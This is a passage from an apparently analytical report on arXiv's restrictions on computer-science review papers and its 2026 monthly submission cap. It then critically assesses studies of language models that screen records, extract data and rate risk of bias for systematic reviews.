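For reviews in 2025, the correction lowers the raw share from 37.6 percent to (0.376 − 0.131) / 0.869, or 28.2 percent. For other papers, it lowers the share only from about 20.4 to 18.9 percent. Without the correction, the gap between reviews and other papers would have looked almost twice as large. The formula assumes that Alpha misses no AI-written papers and that its false-positive rate has stayed the same since 2022.

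| Method and type of paper | AI-written share, 2023 | AI-written share, 2025 | Estimated AI-written papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, reviews | 12.9% | 28.2% | 3,420 |
| Alpha, other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 26,736 |
| Pangram, reviews | 7.4% | 43.3% | 4,783 |
| Pangram, other papers | 2.7% | 23.3% | 26,801 |

Both methods find a higher share of AI writing among reviews. But researchers posted about 142,000 other computer-science papers in 2025, so those account for almost six times as many AI-written papers by Pangram's count and nearly eight times as many by Alpha's. (Pangram's counts are somewhat lower than its percentages imply. Recalculating from the percentages gives a ratio of 6.3.)

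The individual percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Based on the yearly counts, the estimated share of reviews written by AI in 2024 is 24 percent with Alpha but only 9 percent with Pangram. These estimates are based on titles and abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers it had already flagged, it flagged only 58 percent again, so many authors may have used AI mainly for the abstract. On full texts, the shares for 2025 fall to about 26 percent of reviews and 16 percent of other papers. Neither method can distinguish a worthless paper from a sound one whose author asked a model to polish the English.

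Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time and that, going by the counts, arXiv would do better to ban non-review papers instead. Their first claim is better supported than their second. By Pangram's counts, rejecting every review in 2025 would have caught only 15 percent of the AI-written papers. But 39 percent of the rejected papers would have been AI-written, compared with 19 percent under a ban on non-review papers, which would also have left the computer-science section with only reviews.

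The study also covers only papers that arXiv posted, because its authors asked for data on submissions and did not get it. Moderators spend time on the papers they reject too, so if they were already rejecting many AI-written reviews before October 2025, the number of posted reviews understates how much work reviews caused.

### Which subjects lose most

The rule affects some subjects far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2 percent of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as reviews, compared with 15.8 percent in Artificial Intelligence, 9.4 percent in Computation and Language, 5.7 percent in Machine Learning and 2.4 percent in Computer Vision. When they sorted the papers by topic using OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, "Safety Research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7 percent, followed by health informatics at 45.5 percent and education at 33.8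 percent. Several engineering topics were below 5 percent.

The 59.7 percent covers papers under "Safety Research," a general OpenAlex label, so it is not an estimate for alignment research. Much technical alignment work is in the Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Computation and Language categories, where reviews are less common. The rule also doesn't keep all of the "Safety Research" papers off arXiv, since some pass peer review and can be posted afterward. But the rule affects this topic most, even though AI writing is not most common there. Pangram flagged 15.9 percent of the "Safety Research" papers as AI-written, compared with 23.6 percent in health informatics. In fields that work mainly by argument and synthesis, a review or position paper is often the real contribution.

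### The cap on submissions

arXiv tightened other rules before it turned to a cap. From January 2026, new authors needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough, as Gault (2026) recounts. In May arXiv announced year-long suspensions for submitting unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as citations of papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

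Monthly submissions kept rising, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. They grew about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and about 40 percent a year over the last two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in the Artificial Intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled.

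Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month across all categories. The limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, still applies. A paper that moderators reject counts toward the monthly limit, but one that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not. Each paper counts only toward its submitter's monthly limit, not its co-authors'. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

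Total submissions rose in the cap's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 percent more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3 percent over the previous two years. We can't tell from one month what would have happened without the cap, and the mix of papers may have improved.

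### Arguments over the cap

The case for the cap is that AI has made papers faster to write but not faster to moderate. 闻乐 cites the researcher Raphael Wimmer, who used an AI tool to write up a nonexistent experiment in 54 seconds. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complains of authors who split one study into several "salami" papers. Moderators used to restrict only people who submitted more papers than anyone could plausibly write, by a wide margin, but with AI nobody knows how many that is. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works that out and improves its tools.

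Avasthi (2026), in a blog post drafted with the help of Anthropic's Claude, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the hours its volunteers can spare. A researcher who uses AI agents well may get real results much faster than the cap of two papers a month allows. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers at once or a student posting thesis chapters, and because rejected submissions count toward it, it discourages people from submitting anything unusual. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating its submitters. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to rotate theirs too.

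The complaint about targeting seems right, because the cap is hard on a few honest people and easy for an organized group to avoid, although the endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to get. The complaint about volunteer hours is weaker for now. The cap limits each submitter, not the total, which has kept growing, and most researchers don't write 24 papers a year.

Avasthi would rather use software for more of the checking and give faster treatment to papers that come with their data, code and version history. That would suit systematic reviews, which already produce a protocol, search records and extraction tables. But someone, or some software, still has to examine those files, as the ivermectin case showed. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools. The work is in testing and deploying them, and they soon stop being useful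 as AI and its users change.

### Posting and updating an alignment review

For a team that wants to maintain a living review of alignment research, the 2025 rule is a much bigger obstacle than the cap. The team can't post its first version in the computer-science section and invite criticism until a journal or conference accepts the review, and by then developers may have replaced the models it covers.

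arXiv may treat a meta-analysis as a review rather than as research, even though it produces new numbers. Elazar and Antoniak count meta-analyses as reviews, and a contact at arXiv told them that the first filter checks only the title and abstract before a human moderator decides. Filing the paper under statistics may not prevent this, because moderators can move papers between categories.

The cap applies to new submissions, and a revised version of a posted paper counts as a replacement. Replacements are limited to one a week, and only after the fifth version, so a team could update its review every month without reaching the limit. It is less clear whether moderators would want new peer review for a version that reached different conclusions. The cap matters more to a team that writes a separate review for each question, but three members who took turns submitting could still post six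 a month.

The suspension rule is riskier for reviews than for most papers because a review may cite hundreds of works, and a single reference invented by an AI tool could be enough for a year's suspension. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. After the suspension, it may require peer review for everything a suspended author submits, typically until three papers have passed.

Teams can also post elsewhere. Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors an immediate DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite, for surveys that arXiv won't take. But other repositories are also short of moderators. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI models, including papers that tested them, for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was partly meant to encourage authors of AI papers to distribute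 their work in other ways.

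## AI screening of papers, tested against finished reviews

A team keeping a living review of alignment research would have to screen new papers every month. Screening is the part of a review that researchers have most often tried to hand to language models. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data in which the median medical review had 2,928 records to screen by title and abstract. About 8 percent advanced to full-text reading, and 1 percent were included in the review. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) puts human screening time at about 89 seconds per record. At that rate, each screener would need about 72 hours for the median medical review.

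### The usual test

To test a model, researchers give it the title and abstract of each record from a finished review, along with the review's eligibility criteria. The model answers "include" or "exclude", sometimes with a probability, and the researchers compare its answers with the human decisions. This takes little work because people have already screened the records, but the scores can be misleading.

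The human decisions may be wrong. In the review of cell experiments, human screeners wrongly excluded 14 percent of the relevant studies, and a model that kept those studies would have been scored as making errors. Human screeners may also have had information that the model lacked, such as a paper's full text or year of publication.

A model may also have seen the review, including its list of studies, during training. To avoid this, *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) used four reviews published after the training cutoffs of the Llama and Mistral models it tested. Sensitivity averaged 84 percent and specificity 37 percent. Those averages cover 515 prompts, many of them poor, so they don't show how much earlier exposure to a review inflates scores in other studies.

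If researchers try many prompts on the test records and report the best one, some of its success is luck. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests from 229 studies. Researchers reported fixing the test set before tuning the prompt in only one of them. Some of the others may have done so without reporting it.

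Zabaleta and Lin (2026) show in *SciLitBench* that AI screening can find every eligible paper in a test and still miss some in the full review. They labeled 2,000 of the 42,981 records from their own review by hand and found 52 eligible papers. They then compared combinations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on part of that set. One combination found every eligible paper there, so they ran it on the other 40,981 records. It kept 4,165, of which 1,767 were eligible. When they checked a random 500 of the 36,816 rejected records, two were eligible. That rate, 0.4 percent, implies about 147 missed papers across all the rejected records, which would put sensitivity near 92 percent. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77 to 99 percent.

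The choice of reviews matters too. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) notes that one evaluation used only Cochrane reviews, which made up 3.5 percent of the reviews published between 2013 and 2022. Cochrane's criteria are probably clearer than most.

### Why most of the papers a model keeps are ineligible

Take the earlier example of a search that returns 10,000 records, 100 of them eligible, and suppose a model screens them with 97 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. It keeps 97 eligible papers, misses 3, and also keeps 693 of the 9,900 ineligible records, so its precision is 97 / 790, or about 12 percent. In general:

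precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of records that are eligible, here 1 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, the same model would have a precision of about 61 percent.

Even at 12 percent precision, the model saves most of the reading. A person spending 89 seconds on each paper could check the 790 papers in about 20 hours, compared with 247 hours for all 10,000.

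A test set overstates a screening model's precision if it has a larger share of eligible papers than the records the model will screen. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, fine-tuned a small Liquid AI model on 315 labeled abstracts from a review of generative AI in computing education. Its precision was 89 percent on a test set of 56 abstracts, 17 of them eligible, but 2.7 percent on the remaining 8,277 records, of which 34 were eligible. Specificity also fell, from 95 to 86 percent, but even at 95 percent, precision would have been only about 7 percent. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that rejected every one of those records would have agreed with the human decision 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the model.

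Yamoah and colleagues' model missed three eligible papers, as in the example. In the field data, only about one in eight papers that passed the first screening also passed full-text review, so a review with three misses would lose less than one study on average. The effect of losing a study depends on its size. In the worked example of a living review, leaving out the smallest trial would have moved the risk ratio from 0.97 to 0.98, but leaving out the largest would have returned it to 0.87.

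Missed papers do more damage when a review has few studies or looks for a rare harm that a single paper might report. They also do more damage if they have something in common. For example, if a model tended to reject abstracts that report no effect, the pooled estimate would be biased no matter how many other papers the review included.

### Results in medicine

Most of the pooled evidence is about old models. Kataoka and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 15 screening models from 2024 or earlier, which found a pooled sensitivity of 81 percent (95 percent interval 62 to 92). More recent studies report better results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, a 2026 test on five reviews, reports sensitivities of 90 to 100 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1, and 77 to 89 percent for Qwen 2.5. The researchers had repeatedly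 refined the prompts to favor sensitivity.

Kataoka and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to include a paper when in doubt, and chose the settings on a review of animal models of depression. They then tested Gemini 3.0 Flash with those settings on five other reviews, all about sepsis. It missed 4 of 259 eligible papers among 16,645 records, at a total cost of about $23. Sensitivity ranged from 94 to 100 percent, but specificity ranged from 50 to 90 percent, so in one review people would still have had to read half the records. This is probably the best recent evidence for medicine, though all five reviews cover one specialty and the model may have seen the public datasets in training.

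None of the nine further models tested on the depression review between May and September 2026 matched the 96 percent sensitivity of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Among the Gemini Flash models, the two newest, 3.7 and 3.8, had the lowest sensitivity and the highest precision. The newer models tended to exclude papers despite the instruction to include when in doubt. Reviewers can partly correct this by lowering the probability threshold for keeping a paper. Lowering it from 50 to 5 percent raised the sensitivity of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 89 to 97.5 percent but reduced its precision from 72 to 39 percent. At any given sensitivity, the newer models were no more precise than Gemini 3.0 Flash.

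### Results in software engineering

Models are much worse at screening papers in software engineering than in medicine. Software engineering is closer to alignment research than medicine is, because its terms are less settled and its screening criteria often call for interpretation.

Huotala and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, tested eight recent models on 1,726 records sampled from 24 software-engineering reviews, and compared them with seven models first tested 18 months earlier. The older models missed 49 percent of the eligible papers on average and the newer ones missed 59 percent. Average precision rose from 58 to 64 percent. The table sets some of these results beside the others. (The specificities for software engineering are calculated from the published sensitivity and precision.)

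| Model | Test set | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Five sepsis reviews | 0.5–2% | 94–100% | 50–90% | 2–15% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Depression review | 14% | 96% | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | Depression review | 14% | 93% | 84% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Depression review | 14% | 89% | 94% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned Liquid AI model | Computing education review | 0.4% | 91% | 86% | 2.7% |
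| GPT-4o | 24 software-engineering reviews | 21% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 software-engineering reviews | 21% | 41% | 93% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 software-engineering reviews | 21% | 38% | 97% | 75% |

Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) recommend in *LLM4SCREENLIT*. It is the correlation between the model's decisions and the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

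MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of eligible papers that the model keeps and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the same counts for ineligible papers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), averaged across the reviews, rose from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones, but it fell from 0.433 to 0.412 when all the records were pooled. Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress on this task has largely stalled.

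MCC gives no extra weight to missed papers, and it depends heavily on the share of records that are eligible. The model with 97 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity would score only 0.33 on the 10,000 records in the example. With 21 percent of records eligible, as in this sample, it would score 0.84, so the low scores in software engineering reflect poor screening rather than a low share of eligible records.

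"Stalled" is a fair description of models used in this way, but six of the eight ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers without adjusting a threshold. Since the newer models rejected more papers, adjusting the threshold might recover some of the lost sensitivity. Kataoka and colleagues' threshold test suggests that this would lower precision and leave the newer models no better than the older ones, although the test covers only one review. Neither study includes a model released after September 2026.

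The share of eligible papers missed varied more between reviews than between models. In tests of nine models on all 34,528 records, it ranged from 18 percent in one review to 85 percent in another. Two of the reviews are odd tests because they contain only eligible papers, perhaps because their authors had already filtered the lists. But in the five reviews where at most 5 percent of the records were eligible, the models still missed between 26 and 73 percent of the eligible papers.

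### Why models and reviewers disagree

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared human decisions with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 1,044 papers from six software-engineering reviews. They also included Claude Haiku 4.5 for one of the reviews. They examined 108 disagreements individually and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Eligible papers missed | Ineligible papers kept | Example |
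|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic inferred | 14 | 22 | Kept papers on testing AI for a review of AI used in testing |
| Topic not the main focus | 5 | 18 | Kept papers that mention time pressure only as motivation |
| Unclear boundary of a term | 12 | 7 | Rejected a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry |
| Information missing from the abstract | 10 | 3 | Rejected a paper on estimating effort that did not mention expert judgment |
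| Too much weight on a keyword | 0 | 8 | Kept a diabetes study that mentioned open-source software |
| Criteria combined wrongly | 4 | 0 | Rejected papers that met one of two alternative criteria |

(These counts add up the paper's own table. Its text gives slightly lower totals for two of the causes.)

The other five disagreements appear to have been human errors. In four of them, people had overlooked an eligible paper that a model had flagged. There may have been more errors, because the researchers checked only the papers on which a model and a person disagreed.

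Several of these causes would affect alignment reviews. A model that confuses testing AI with using AI for testing could also confuse research on overseeing AI with research on using AI as an overseer. Reviewers would have to define words such as "deception" before people or models could screen for them consistently.

Clearer criteria help only a little. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven reviews on which models had done badly, splitting compound rules and removing those that nobody could check from an abstract. Average sensitivity rose from 12 to 17 percent.

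Mäntylä and colleagues also recommend giving the model each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code. When Huotala and colleagues computed decisions from the models' answers on each criterion, the models missed ten more eligible papers on average. One wrong answer is enough to exclude a paper, so a model that is right 95 percent of the time on each of six criteria would keep only about 74 percent of eligible papers if its errors were independent. But Huotala and colleagues asked about all the criteria in one request, so separate requests might still do better.

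### A second screener or a panel of models

The most cautious way to save labor is to have one person read every record, replace the second person with a model, and have someone settle the disagreements. If the person misses 14 percent of eligible papers and the model misses 10 percent, together they would miss 1.4 percent if their errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because an abstract that leaves out key information is hard for both. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 alongside two human reviewers at the full-text stage, which can catch errors but saves no reading.

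Other teams combine the decisions of several models. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept a decision only if three models agree and send the other records to a person. They used GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier. The three models agreed on 82 percent of 2,499 abstracts, with a sensitivity of 99 percent and a precision of 84 percent on those abstracts. A majority vote on all 2,499 had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a precision of 58 percent. This comparison favors unanimity because only the unanimous results exclude the hard cases, but sending those cases to people is still sensible.

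As a safeguard, people first screen 10 to 20 percent of the records, and the team goes back to manual screening if the models do badly on that sample. If 1 percent of 10,000 records are eligible, a 15 percent sample would contain about 15 eligible papers. Models that found all 15 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 82 percent.

A team can also keep any paper that at least one model accepts. This raises sensitivity, but one poor model can let in many ineligible papers. In one of Mäntylä and colleagues' reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any mention of industry as a sign that the study took place there. Keeping every paper that either of two models accepted would have left 228 papers, while the human screener kept 33. Zabaleta and Lin tried different voting thresholds and found that catching the last few eligible papers meant keeping many more ineligible ones. Their best combination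 had a precision of 45 percent at a sensitivity of at least 95 percent, 41 percent at 98 percent, and 27.5 percent when it missed nothing in the test set.

### Why agreement between models proves little

The case for having models vote rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Voting leaves accuracy at 80 percent if they all make the same errors, because the models then agree whether they are right or wrong.

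Language models are likely to share errors because they are trained on much of the same text and screen the same incomplete abstracts. In Huotala and colleagues' full dataset, chance-corrected agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect, yet the models missed about half of the eligible papers. High agreement is easy to reach when 88 percent of the records are ineligible, because models that reject nearly all records will agree on nearly all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed most with the others and missed the fewest eligible papers when all the records were pooled.

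Models can also be wrong when they all agree. Among the eligible papers on which all three models agreed, they rejected 12 percent in one of the four older datasets that Hilkenmeier and colleagues reanalyzed and 15 percent in another. A team that reads only the disputed records will miss those papers, so it also needs to check a random sample of the records that every model rejected.

### Ranking with a stopping rule

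A model can put the papers most likely to be eligible first instead of rejecting any. In active learning, a person labels a few records, and the software ranks the rest and updates the ranking after each new decision. Kataoka and colleagues offer this in their tool, with a simple classifier that runs in the browser. They also calculated that, in the sepsis reviews, reviewers who ranked papers by Gemini's probabilities could have found 95 percent of the eligible ones and saved 46 to 89 percent of the screening, compared with reading in random order.

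That calculation uses hindsight, because in a live review nobody knows when they have reached 95 percent. Some teams stop after a fixed number of ineligible records in a row, which is simple but doesn't guarantee that they have reached it. Kataoka and colleagues' tool also includes a statistical rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen. In the rule's simplest form, reviewers stop following the ranking at some point and read the remaining records in random order.

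Suppose reviewers have read 2,000 of 10,000 records and found 95 eligible papers. If those are less than 95 percent of all the eligible papers, at least six must remain among the 8,000 unread records. The chance that a random sample of n unread records contains none of the six is about (1 − n / 8,000)⁶. This falls below 5 percent when n reaches about 3,100, so the reviewers can stop if they read that many randomly chosen records without finding an eligible paper. They will then have read about 5,100 records in total. For a target of 99 percent, missing even one paper would leave them short, so they would have to read 7,600 of the 8,000.

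This takes a lot of reading, but the rule gives readers a stated target and the risk of missing it, which a model's yes-or-no decisions don't provide. The rule also works with any ranking, because a poor one adds to the reading but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Full automation

If nobody checks the model's decisions, low precision lets ineligible papers into the review as well as creating extra work. Kataoka and colleagues cite a study of six thoracic-surgery meta-analyses in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had a pooled sensitivity of 87 percent and specificity of 96 percent at the full-text stage. At those rates, the models would keep about 84 of the 97 eligible papers and 28 of the 693 ineligible ones from the base-rate example. A quarter of the studies in the review would be ineligible, and 16 of the original 100 eligible papers would be missing. Newer models may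 do better on full texts, but errors at the two stages would still add up. Systems such as otto-SR and CESAR extend automation to later steps of a review.

Full automation is more defensible when mistakes are easy to correct. A model could run the monthly search of a living review and alert the team to likely new studies, or fill in a first draft of an evidence map. If reviewers want to pool results, a person still needs to read the papers the model keeps and a random sample of those it rejects.

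## Data extraction and whole reviews by AI

After screening, reviewers have to copy out each study's results, judge its risk of bias and pool the numbers. Researchers have tested language models on each of these tasks and on whole reviews, but most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced.

### Copying results out of papers

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, had three models extract data from 58 trials in six meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopedics. They used one general prompt and others that named the outcomes that mattered for each topic. They built their answer key from the trials rather than relying on the published meta-analyses, and measured what share of the items each model found (recall) and what share of its entries were right (precision). The table gives the scores for statistical results,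 such as means and group sizes.

| Model | General prompt: precision | General prompt: recall | Tailored prompt: precision | Tailored prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.1% | 44.5% | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| Grok 3 | 93.9% | 38.9% | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 21.4% | 81.4% | 38.1% |

With the general prompt, the models left out more than half of the numbers, though most of what they entered was right. Across all types of data, missing items made up 88 percent of the errors and wrong values 10 percent. In one case a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. Tailored prompts raised recall by about 15 points on average. Merging the three models' answers raised it by 6, and asking a model to check its own work by only 2. (Gemini also did the scoring, without knowing which model had produced an answer. People agreed with its verdicts on 96 percent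 of a sample of 900.)

Omissions are safer than wrong numbers because a reviewer can see an empty cell and go back to the paper. But some systems enter wrong numbers instead of leaving cells empty. Developers built an open-source extraction system on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 290 trials of therapy for insomnia. They later tried it on five newer trials with OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. It gave a value for 93.5 percent of the items that people had extracted and the correct value for only 74.9 percent, so about a fifth of its answers were wrong.

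The developers also tried asking GPT-4o about four items at a time, then asking again about anything it had left blank. On ten psoriasis trials, this raised accuracy from 84 to 96 percent. On the insomnia trials it lowered accuracy from 72 to 55 percent, because the model filled in about 97 percent of the items that should have stayed blank. The psoriasis trials had few missing items, so this error had little effect there. Repeatedly asking a model for a number that isn't in the paper will probably produce a false one. The system's main advantage is that nobody has to prompt it for each item. At 30 seconds a prompt, 50 items from each of 20 trials would take a person more than eight hours.

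In practice, a person would usually check the model's work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in a study within reviews, an experiment on review methods run inside real reviews. In six ongoing reviews, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, while other reviewers extracted the same data without AI. The team used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced each answer.

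The AI-assisted method got 9.0 percent of items wrong, and the human-only method got 11.0 percent wrong. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5 and 2.7 percent, and most errors in both groups were omissions. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The two methods gave matching answers on only 77 percent of items. Their error rates add up to 20 percent, but they differed on 23 percent of items, so the adjudicators must have accepted both answers in some of those cases.

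The difference in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. They don't overlap, but they match a calculation that treats every item as independent. With about 148 items per study, one misread table can produce many errors at once. The time saved matters more, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track consistently, and it may vary between settings. In a small randomized crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, AI assistance cut the average time by 7.9 minutes, with an interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost.

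### Why numbers are harder than text

On the five newer insomnia trials, o3 got 82 percent of text items and 74 percent of numbers right, while GPT-4o got 69 and 60 percent. Both models scored lower on numbers partly because a number has to match the reference answer exactly, while a text answer only has to mean the same thing.

The rest probably comes from how papers present numbers. A trial's country or design usually appears in a sentence. A number in a table makes sense only with its row, column heading and sometimes a footnote, and converting a PDF to plain text can separate it from all of them. A graph may not show the number at all, so someone has to estimate it from the axis. Most extraction tools built before language models also struggled with tables and figures, according to training slides from Cochrane. Alignment researchers often plot their main results for several models and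 settings at once, so their papers may be harder to extract data from than reports of drug trials.

A model can also copy a number correctly but from the wrong result, because trials often report the same outcome on several scales and at several times. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defines each result it needs by study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. A language model selects the reported result that fits, while ordinary code does the arithmetic and confirms that each cited passage exists. If the system can't single out one result, it leaves the item unresolved. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86 percent for delivering complete results from materials the researchers supplied. When it ran several stages in sequence on seven cases, the score was 77 percent, about 10 points above the best alternative.

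Even a careful comparison with the paper can miss some errors. Suppose a trial has 50 patients in each group and reports a standard error of 1.2 for each group's average. The meta-analysis needs the standard deviation, which is 1.2 × √50, or about 8.5. If the model enters 1.2 as the standard deviation, the software will calculate a standard error of 1.2 / √50, or 0.17. Because a trial's weight is one over its squared standard error, the trial will get 50 times the weight it should. Someone who checks the entry will find 1.2 in the paper and may well approve it.

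### Risk-of-bias judgments

Models do worse at judging risk of bias. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 trials to ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 in spring 2025. They compared the models' ratings with those in published reviews using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 with Cochrane's older tool and from 0.06 to 0.13 with the newer RoB 2.

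Trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the tool is to apply consistently. But each model also gave inconsistent ratings when the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.52 for its two sets. The models also failed to fetch publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. Without a protocol, it is hard to tell whether investigators chose which results to report after seeing them.

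Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses and compared o3's ratings with those of the original reviewers and a new panel that had not seen the reviewers' ratings. The model rated 17 trials as high risk, the panel 11 and the original reviewers six. Only five of o3's 17 were among the panel's 11. The panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to 54 percent of the trials, compared with 46 percent for o3 and the panel.

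Like o3, the new panel was stricter than the original reviewers, so the model's strictness may not always be a mistake. When it is, a team that relies on the model will tend to underrate the certainty of evidence. Under Core GRADE, the team might also exclude sound trials from an analysis restricted to those at low risk of bias.

Agreement scores also depend heavily on the statistic. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini exactly matched the human consensus on 64.5 percent of judgments, while two human reviewers matched each other on 81 percent. The model's kappa was only 0.20, but its Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement, was 0.88. Both measures gave partial credit for near misses, but they correct for chance differently, and kappa can be very low when most studies fall into the same category.

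### The otto-SR case

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, June 2025) reported that an AI system called otto-SR reproduced and updated a full issue of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which the paper equated to about 12 work-years of traditional labor. After the search, GPT-4.1 screens the papers and o3-mini extracts the data, according to the UBC Wiki. Between those steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the PDFs, according to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. After extraction, the system pools the results.

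Before the Cochrane test, the developers compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7 percent and a specificity of 97.9 percent, compared with 81.7 and 98.1 percent for the researchers. On 4,495 items from 495 studies, it extracted 93.1 percent correctly, while the researchers extracted 79.7 percent correctly.

These comparisons may overstate the system's advantage. The screening test used the original reviewers' final decisions as the answer key, and people who had not worked on a review would probably apply its criteria somewhat differently. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, people working without AI extracted 89 percent of items correctly, nine points more than the people in the otto-SR test. People working with AI extracted 91 percent correctly, close to otto-SR's 93 percent. The two studies used different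 papers and items, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of otto-SR's 13-point lead came from a weak human comparison group.

The time comparison is also between different amounts of work. The Cochrane reviewers had already chosen the questions and written the eligibility criteria, and otto-SR reproduced only each review's primary analysis. The estimate of 12 work-years looks high, too. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated system, cites an average of about 1,100 person-hours for a traditional review. At that rate, twelve reviews would take about 13,200 hours, or a little over seven work-years at 1,800 hours a year.

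Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, cites a report in *Nature* that the team had updated one review in 20 minutes. Skeptics were urging caution, according to the *Nature* headline. The abstract of a revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* omits the two days and the 12 work-years. It states that two people checked the screening and extraction before the results counted, but not how long this took. If the system's specificity was still 97.9 percent on the 146,276 citations for the Cochrane reviews, it would have kept about 3,000 ineligible papers that would still need to be removed.

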